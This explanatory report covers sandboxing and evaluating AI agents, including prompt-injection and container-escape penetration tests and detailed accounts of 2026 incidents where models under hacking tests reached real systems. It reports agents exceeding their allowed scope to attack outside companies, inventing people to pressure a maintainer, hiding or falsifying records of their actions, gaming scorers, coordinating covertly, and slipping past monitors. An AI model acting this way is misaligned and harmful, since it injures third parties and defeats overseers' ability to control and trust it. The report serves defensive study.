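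A broker prevents the theft of a credential but not its misuse. A hijacked agent can still ask the broker to delete a table, so least privilege still matters for the account behind the broker. The broker also becomes critical to security. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists brokers and the systems that issue credentials among the components whose compromise undermines the security of everything else.

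Sharing one credential among many workloads is dangerous because it gives them all the same identity. Each workload can read or replace what the others store. An attacker who raises that identity's rights raises them for every workload, and logs that record only the credential cannot show which workload was responsible. Revoking the credential stops every workload at once, so staff may hesitate to do it. OpenAI's agents used a shared credential for the package service to leave messages for one another, without needing a software flaw. Giving each workload a separate, short-lived credential avoids most of these problems.

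### What a network filter cannot judge

Even network rules that work perfectly can let data leak. If an agent may use the company's mail service to send a weekly sales report, a hijacked agent can email the same figures to a competitor using the host, request type and credential that the rules allow. To catch this, a proxy that decrypts the message would still need information about who the recipient is and whether that person should have the figures.

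Pirch and colleagues found this gap in all four of the assistants they attacked. All four sent messages to outsiders they had no reason to contact, even NemoClaw, which was the only one that blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses. The researchers recommend applying the same limits to every channel, including web requests, email, chat and commands, because an attacker who finds one blocked will try another.

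Controls of this kind belong in the program that runs the agent's tools. It can grant permission for each tool separately, so that an extension that reports the weather cannot open private email. It can also limit the values the model fills in as a tool's arguments. A mail tool might accept only recipients from a fixed list, and a database tool might accept a customer number but no free-form query. The program checks each call against a schema, a formal description of the values a tool accepts, and rejects calls that do not match. Weak schemas reintroduce ordinary software bugs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found attackers could run code through 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks.

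Human approval is the last of these controls, and people rely on it too much. It suits rare and serious actions, such as payments. When requests come every few minutes, people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. An approval can also cover more than the user realises. In Anthropic's programming agent, a standing rule that allows a command also lets the agent retry it outside the sandbox if it fails inside, unless the user turns these retries off.

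### Penetration tests of two agent systems

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these controls work in commercial products. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two proprietary products that their team at IBM Research attacked with permission in 2025. The team wanted to know whether stricter development processes had made the products safer than open-source agents, and found that in these two cases they had not.

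One product was an assistant for GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report bugs as "issues". When a developer tagged an issue, one set of agents located the fault and another could write a repair. The testers had the source code and a separate copy of the system to attack. They acted both as an outsider who could only post issues and as an owner who could change a project's code.

With only an outsider's access, the testers were able to run code on the assistant's servers. They put instructions in an issue and used formatting to hide them from people reading the page, but the assistant received the full text. The assistant could use only approved commands, which the developers had chosen largely from those that agents used most in benchmark tests. Some of these commands had little-known features that start other programs, so the testers could get around the restriction. They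 then opened a connection from the container to their own server. The container could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' projects.

The developers had treated the tag as consent to whatever the agent did next, but the person who applied it could not see the instructions. Existing monitoring also missed the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

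The other product let customers build their own agents and define tools in Python. Running code was therefore a feature, so the testers examined the environment in which it ran. At one point the model's output warned that the code they had requested might be unsafe, but the model wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page ran customers' code without involving the model, so the model could not block unsafe code there. The container had no restrictions on outbound connections and did little filtering of system calls. It also held leftover certificates and the addresses of internal services, and files from one session remained in later ones, where another customer might find them.

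Eykholt and colleagues reported their findings to the developers. They recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, allowing outbound connections only to named destinations, and basing tool access on the user, the data and the task rather than on a fixed role. Two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are, and the tests predate many of the designs described above. The tests do show how one missing control makes another failure worse. Blocking outbound connections by default would not have prevented the command list from failing, but it would have stopped the testers' connection to their own server.

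### Enforcement outside the agent

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, conclude from failures like these that many current defences rely on the agent to restrict itself, through instructions, training or checks inside its own program. An attacker who controls the agent's reasoning may then control the defence too. Tran and colleagues propose pairing each agent with a sidecar, a small companion program that intercepts everything the agent sends. The sidecar allows each request, removes sensitive parts, refuses it or asks the user. A separate control system, which the agent cannot reach, sets the sidecar's rules. An agent starts with no access and receives narrow permissions that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

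The end-to-end argument, an old principle of network design, seems to count against this. Under this principle, a function belongs at a network's endpoints when only they can perform it completely. Tran and colleagues reply that the endpoint here is the agent, which cannot reliably block its own leaks if an attacker can manipulate it.

That reply is convincing for destinations, which a fixed rule can check without information from the agent, but weaker for content. Medical details may be fine to send to a health service and wrong to send to a restaurant's booking system, so the sidecar has to assess the context, partly from information that the agent supplies. Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker could falsify that information and get a bad request approved. They also concede that the sidecar cannot track data once an outside service has it, that inspecting incoming traffic is much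 harder, and that fixed rules work poorly for agents that create other agents as they work. They present a reference design without test results. Its simplest part, a limit on destinations that the agent cannot alter, has the longest record in ordinary networks.

### Packages and one database

An agent might need to install charting packages and read a database of sales figures. In this example, its code runs in a secure virtual machine, the model runs elsewhere, and one of the packages is malicious.

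The quickest design allows connections to the public package registry and the database server, and puts the database password in the sandbox. A more careful design replaces the registry with an internal mirror and has a broker supply the password for a read-only account. The strictest design installs the packages from a fixed snapshot before the agent starts, then closes the network. The agent then has one tool, which runs a few prepared queries and returns a limited number of rows. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can change the network policy in this way, and confirms that the new policy is in force before the agent runs its first command.

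| Design | What a compromised agent could do to the database | How it could send data out | What else it could attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed destinations, password in the sandbox | Read, change or delete anything the account permits | Upload it to the public registry through an attacker's account | Any reachable system that accepts the same password |
| Mirror and broker, read-only account | Read every table the account can open | Through the mirror, if the mirror has a flaw or passes requests on to the internet | The mirror, the broker and other users of the mirror |
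| Packages installed first, one query tool | Read the rows that the prepared queries return | Hidden in its answer to the user | The query tool |

The mirror and broker are a large improvement, mostly because the account is read-only. A compromised agent could still copy the whole sales history if it found a way through the mirror, so the operator should make the mirror read-only and cut it off from the internet. A proxy that permits only downloads would also improve the quickest design, although download requests can carry data out.

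The strictest design is the least convenient. Someone has to write the queries in advance, and an agent that finds partway through that it needs another package has to stop and ask. That inconvenience is probably justified for customer records, but the mirror and broker would be enough for figures the company has already published. Under all three designs, the agent can still draw a false chart, and the user would have to compare it with the database to find out.

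## How sandboxed tests reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models they were testing had attacked other people's systems: OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and AISI on 4 August. All three were measuring how well models can hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. OpenAI's models had no direct internet connection but got online through a service they were allowed to use. Anthropic's models ran on machines that were online by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its models internet access.

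### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack on a test program. Each agent had its own container and no intended way to contact other agents, but many containers logged in to OpenAI's internal package service with the same credential. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

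OpenAI traces the first signs of trouble to training runs that spring. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden connections, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know what the messages meant.

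On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something probing machines across the research network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. By then the agents had held administrator rights over the service for a day. They kept them until 5 July, when responders investigating a crash caused by the agents' heavy use discovered the intrusion. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flawed functions and built a replacement. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

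The repair closed the hole the agents had used but left the package service as an indirect path to the internet. By 8 July, agents had found a different, previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt service and were online again. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their container. One tried to connect to the internet from there, and OpenAI's network rules correctly blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, which the rules allowed.

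Once online, the agents searched Hugging Face for material about their tasks and found login tokens that some users had left publicly visible. Between 11 and 13 July, they combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code in 41 of its workers, the production programs that process its datasets. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. They went from one worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a relay, but they did not breach Modal's own platform.

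METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best picture of the scale. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest.

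Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a separate attack on its own research systems. Agents had broken out of the package service's container through a publicly known flaw in the host's kernel. In another run, agents had regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left in the service. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, and the alert led it to connect them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face and almost eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw forbidden internet access.

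### Anthropic's open test environments

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs and halted all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found the three incidents, which involved six runs and went back to April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three happened in environments run by Irregular, the testing company that partnered with Anthropic on these exercises.

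The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but did not say which systems they could attack. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the machines were online. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have exposed the mistake sooner.

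The models therefore had no network boundary to break through. In the most damaging case, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, in which it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real but did not stop for that reason.

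Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public Python library. It spent most of a very long run trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package stayed up for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

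An unreleased research model caused the third incident. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. The model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system, then identified the company as real and stopped.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. In August, staff collecting transcripts (the full records of test runs) for METR found a set that the search had not covered. One, from January, showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems after it had failed to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The total is now seven runs in four incidents, the oldest of which went unnoticed for about seven months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed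 to reach in July had detected the intrusion into its systems.

### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new simulated network with an older one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. That boundary held, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

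In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned. Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

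One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. So 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often a fresh run would go wrong.

AISI's security team noticed on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff were reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was impressive, but using Tor had made the agent conspicuous. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general, not what the agents were doing in the test,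 so an agent that kept to ordinary web traffic might have carried on for longer.

The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI says it had accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

### The incidents side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None directly, but an internal package service could reach it | None intended, but open by mistake | Open on purpose |
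| Models | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Mythos 5 (17 actions) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2 actions) |
| Extent | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 7 runs in 4 incidents | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Effect outside | Production systems compromised, private code and credentials copied | Several organisations' systems broken into, production data exposed | Serious attempts failed, no resulting harm found |
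| Control that failed or was missing | Isolation of the package service, and a firm stop after the early alerts | A check that the network was closed | Limits on which sites agents could use |
| How the tester found out | An alert about its own systems, after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Network monitoring |
| Delay | 9 days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face | Up to about 7 months | 3 days |

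None of the three had a monitor that could stop a run as soon as an agent went outside its task. OpenAI has since installed a system that reads the models' written reasoning, and calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Such monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tested one of its own on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything around it was simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

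### Configuration, task design or the model

Closing the network would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents and most of AISI's, whatever the models were inclined to do. That doesn't explain why the models attacked strangers when they got the chance. The organisations disagree about how much the reason matters, and Anthropic has changed its position on this twice.

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools). The prompt had said there was no internet access, so the models had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also reassured that its newest model had stopped on its own.

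A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still put much of the blame on operations, and conceded that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. But it also faulted the models, which may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

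In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation, which had inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. It now considered that inference a mistake. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 transcript, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was seeing real systems in about 1% of its actions.

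The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package, with much stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% with or without the stronger evidence. It abandoned the plan only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

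These experiments replay parts of a single transcript, and other AI models did most of the scoring. Even so, they suggest that the false statement about internet access only partly explains the model's behaviour. Contradicting the statement outright kept the model from uploading the package as planned, but strong evidence that it was false made no clear difference to what the model did. There is also less reason for July's optimism about the newest model. When Anthropic replayed that model's run from the point where it recognised a real company, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

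Another experiment on the same model suggests that task design played a part. When Anthropic told the model that it could give up without penalty if its environment had failed, the model abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. All three organisations had set tasks that were impossible, or that looked impossible to the agent. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model. These are 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the task. However, AISI also reports that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

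AISI accepts more of the blame than the companies do. It cites its open network, lack of dedicated monitoring and lack of any instruction against deceiving people, along with the agents' persistence. But according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI also called the Mythos 5 episode the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

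OpenAI describes its incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings and using tools in unintended ways, and that such probing became more common as training went on. Agents had been leaving messages for each other since the spring. Anthropic's models and AISI's agents then did comparable things without a large message board.

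Experiments at Anthropic support the idea that training is partly responsible. The company deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that a model could cheat on, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models ever did.

Anthropic also partly attributes Mythos 5's bad behaviour to a training decision it now regards as a mistake. It had trained a version with exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, but released one trained without them because staff found it more usable. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rates are still high, but Anthropic designed the test to provoke such behaviour, and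 the models acted this way only after writing, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were fake.

Both companies argue that their released products are much safer. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These results are reassuring for customers but don't help testers much, because testers work with those filters off.

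METR and OpenAI disagree about what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to their tasks. METR found they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many were already sure their tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by the Redwood researcher who took part in the investigation, reports that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They were still looking for a way to make the scorer accept it, and some falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

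If METR is right, keeping the answers out of reach would not have removed the motive. Anthropic first defended its models by saying they had made an honest mistake about what was real. That defence is weaker for OpenAI's models, because METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

METR's review is a limited check on OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI took out nothing else important to the conclusions. The reviewers used AI agents for much of the analysis and could not question the research model. Their remit did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training. The decisions to let the tests continue after 27 June and to restart them on 7 July are therefore known only from OpenAI's own account.

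Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation by METR, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* AISI was still settling the scope of its own review with METR when it published its account.

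## Running a sandboxed test and judging its result

A tester who has sealed off a model still has to give it a task, record what it does and decide what the record proves. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use the term "AI sandbox" for that whole experiment. The enforced boundary, which is what most engineers mean by a sandbox, is one part of it. The three researchers, who work at Fujitsu, define an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing an AI system at limited risk, with ways to isolate the system, observe it, intervene and keep evidence. They divide it into eight parts:

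| Part | Meaning | Example from a test of hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | What the tester wants to learn about | The model and the program that connects it to its tools |
| Environment | The world in which the system acts | A fictional company's network |
| Boundary | What separates the experiment from everything else | A virtual machine with no internet access |
| Controlled inputs | What the tester can vary | The prompt, the time limit, the network's defences |
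| Monitors | What measures the run | Logs of commands and connections |
| Interventions | Ways to interrupt the run | A switch that ends it and cuts every connection |
| Saved evidence | What remains for reviewers | Transcripts, settings and software versions |
| Residual risk | What the controls leave uncovered | An unknown flaw in the virtual machine software |

Benchmarks and simulators are often confused with AI sandboxes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that testers use to compare models on a narrow ability, and it does not confine the models. ExploitGym, the benchmark in OpenAI's July tests, had the same tasks whether or not the models stayed inside their containers. A simulator imitates part of the world, such as city traffic for a driving program, and lets testers repeat dangerous situations cheaply. Testers can apply its results to real streets only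 if somebody has compared the simulation with real traffic.

A cyber range, such as AISI's Zero Energy, is a closed network for practising attack and defence. It comes closest to an AI sandbox because it already has a boundary and keeps records. A regulatory sandbox, such as those provided for in the EU's AI Act, is a legal arrangement under which companies try out a product while a regulator supervises. The arrangement does not itself isolate a model. It produces approvals and reports, and Singh and colleagues caution against mistaking participation for technical validation.

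### From choosing the boundary to rebuilding it

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows. Those practices, AISI's sandboxing toolkit and the lessons AISI drew from its July incident together give a fairly complete sequence of steps for a sandboxed test. Most of the steps respond to failures from that summer.

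Testers first assess what harm an agent could do. *Securing AI testing environments*, by Australian officials, recommends working out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and giving it short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. The type of isolation then depends on the risk. AISI's toolkit for its Inspect framework has three plug-ins: Docker Compose for a group of containers, Kubernetes for larger environments that start and stop containers on demand, and Proxmox for full virtual machines in high-risk tests. The senior person responsible for a test and the technical lead choose case by case. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit.

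The toolkit rates tools, host and network separately, which is useful because a test can be secure in one and unprotected in another. AISI's own July test ran its agents inside virtual machines but gave them an open internet connection. Anthropic's default for hacking tests is stricter. The sandbox has no internet access, its only outside connection goes to the model, and the keys for that connection are kept outside the sandbox.

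Someone then has to check that the sandbox is isolated. Anthropic wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, because its own incidents happened on machines that its staff believed were offline. It also wants them to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise this trial, which runs on a machine with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.

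Testers run some evaluations thousands of times to catch rare failures. If a model would escape the sandbox once in 1,000 runs, a trial of 100 runs would miss the problem about 90% of the time, whereas a trial of 5,000 runs would almost certainly include an escape and probably several. Anthropic therefore asks for trials with many runs.

A trial with no escape can also mean that the model refused to try. When AISI asked Claude Mythos 5.2 to escape from simulated sandboxes, the model refused in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. Testers have to count refusals separately because a refusal gives no information about the sandbox's boundary.

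Checks like these can also turn up more mundane faults. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Testers also need to check that the task can be completed. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents with a broken task or an offline target often look for some other way to finish. AISI describes a hacking evaluation that its staff had accidentally made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

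Testers can check that a challenge is solvable by having a person or a script solve it in the finished environment, and again during a long evaluation. One of Anthropic's incidents began when a target machine shut itself down after 24 hours. Some tests deliberately use impossible tasks to find out whether a model will cheat. These tests are legitimate, but they need an especially strong boundary because they tempt the model to look for a workaround.

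The prompt should then state which systems are in scope, what the model may do and where the network ends. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over claims such as "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if someone leaves the network open by mistake, while the claim becomes false, as it did in Anthropic's tests. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

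Instructions are still a weak control. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replicated AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Better information about the scope would not have stopped those attacks.

While the test runs, Anthropic wants a monitor to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor should be given the scope of the exercise, since in a hacking test a permitted attack and a crime can use identical commands and differ only in their target. Anthropic's own monitor looks for attempts to probe or leave the environment and blocks them before they take effect. Before the incidents, the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had ended.

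Monitors may be getting less reliable, however. In AISI's simulated escape tests, the monitor checked a model's actions but not its written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the escapes Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alert, 凤凰网 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, though the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. Letting the monitor read the written reasoning would help, but perhaps less than it used to. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected. It is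 therefore sensible to use a monitor alongside a closed boundary, but having one is a poor reason to open that boundary.

If the monitor reports a violation, the run should end at once. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that a suspicious run did not have to stop, and its agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. Anthropic's system ends the task automatically and alerts a person. The Australian officials recommend testing the emergency shutdown in advance, so operators know they can isolate the systems.

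A test may leave material behind after it ends. After AISI shut down its July test, its agents' material was still on GitHub, and AISI and GitHub had to remove it together. So the shutdown plan should also cover which credentials to revoke and which outside services to contact.

The tester should save the evidence before cleaning up. Singh and colleagues list six kinds of record: the scenarios, the platform's settings and versions, the trace of what happened, the ground truth for checking that trace, any faults or attacks the tester introduced, and the approvals. Without the platform's settings, a reviewer cannot tell whether a better score came from the model or from a change in the test software. Anthropic could trace its earliest incident to January because it still had the transcripts.

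The saved copy has to be stored where the agent cannot write to it, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions. Somebody also has to read it. After its incident, AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading. It has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Last, the tester discards the environment and builds a new one so that later agents cannot use what earlier ones left behind, as happened at both OpenAI and AISI. While rebuilding, the tester also fixes whatever failed, then repeats the checks. This can take a while. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most evaluations could resume.

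### Realism against containment

Closing the network makes a test safer but less realistic. Without the internet access that human attackers have, a model might perform worse in the test than it would for a criminal, which is why AISI had left the network open in July.

Testers switch off the developer's filters for a similar reason. With the filters on, a failed attack may show only that the filters worked, and the tester wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past them. AISI describes both choices as common practice at the time. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that models in ordinary use have internet access, so better testing practices will not solve the whole problem.

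The main argument for running tests without internet access is that people online have not agreed to take part. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's incident was one of them, and AISI admits that in several cases people only narrowly prevented harm by being vigilant. Internet access can also make scores a poor measure of a model's own ability, because the model may find the answer online or find notes from another run.

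Disconnecting a sandbox from the internet is less of a drawback than it used to be, at least for measuring skill. OpenAI's two Astra models took over Zero Energy without internet access, although the range lacked the cloud services that most real organisations use for logins and security. Help Net Security reports that AISI also said better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results, so even a successful test does not show the most a model can do.

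Testers can switch filters off in a closed sandbox without endangering anyone outside, as long as the boundary holds. In July, the AISI agents had both reduced filters and a route to the public, which was more dangerous than either one alone would have been.

Several designs lie between a sealed sandbox and the open internet, such as allowing only particular connections. AISI already did this in all its other evaluations, and after the incident it began building similar controls into its cyber ranges. Its teams now have to justify internet access each time. Anthropic will consider tests that need the internet, but first works with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. That condition could be hard to meet, given how AISI's monitor did against Mythos 5.2.

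Testers can also simulate the outside world, including its people. Järviniemi and colleagues did this for the July incident, and Anthropic has run simulations in which a second model produces the result of every tool call. This harms no real maintainer or company, so testers can study behaviour that would be irresponsible to provoke on the real internet. In September, AISI used simulations to show that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

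Testers can also work in stages, from a fixed benchmark through a simulation to a supervised trial in real conditions. Singh and colleagues recommend stating, for each stage, which assumption it now tests and which controls it adds for the new risk. This is slower, but it keeps a model that attacks simulated strangers from reaching real ones. It is much harder to establish whether a model that behaves well in the simulation will also behave well outside it.

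### A claim and its weakest evidence

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for how much a test result can support. The tester writes down the claim and lists every kind of evidence whose failure would be enough to invalidate it. Each kind gets a grade of absent, weak, moderate or strong, and evidence too unclear to grade counts as absent. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade on the list. In symbols, L(D) = min e(d), where L(D) is the strongest grade that claim D can have, e(d) is the grade of evidence kind d, and the minimum covers all the kinds that D needs.

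Their example of a tool-using agent shows how severe this is. The agent has done well on WebArena, which provides working copies of websites, and ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools that track earlier actions. Its developer wants to claim that it can safely operate customers' real accounts.

| Evidence the claim needs | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A full record of the agent's actions | Strong | The test saved every step |
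| Repeatable results | Strong | The tasks have fixed versions |
| Resistance to malicious instructions in web pages | Weak | The test left them out |
| Similar consequences in the test and in real use | Weak | The test left out actions that nobody can undo |
| Limits on what the agent can do with a real account | Absent | Nobody tested whether the limits hold |

The claim is therefore graded absent, and running more tasks would not change that. If the developer now tests the account limits properly and the grade for that evidence rises to moderate, the claim's grade rises only to weak, because two other kinds of evidence are still weak. Both have to improve before the claim's grade can rise again.

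The developer could instead claim only that the agent completes these tasks with these simulated tools. This claim does not cover real accounts, so the last three rows no longer matter and the grade could be strong. Singh and colleagues allow dropping a row for this reason, but not because its grade is inconvenient.

The rule is conservative and rather blunt. A claim with one weak support gets the same grade as a claim with five, so Singh and colleagues also keep the full list of grades. The grades are the researchers' judgements, made for this example without running new tests. Parts that work separately can fail in combination, so a strong result is not a probability of safety. The result also depends heavily on who writes the list, because a tester who forgets a row can end up with a better grade. Even so, the rule makes it harder for a tester to use a high score to hide a missing test.

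Falsifying the saved evidence can also make the verdict too favorable, but only if it hides all of the weakest points. The records of those points therefore need the most protection.

### When the model suspects a test

Predicting a model's behavior after release from a test requires evidence that the model behaves the same way outside the test, and that evidence is getting harder to obtain. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. Mythos 5.2 may have considered that it was being evaluated without being convinced of it, and the 96% figure does not measure how often the suspicion changed its behavior.

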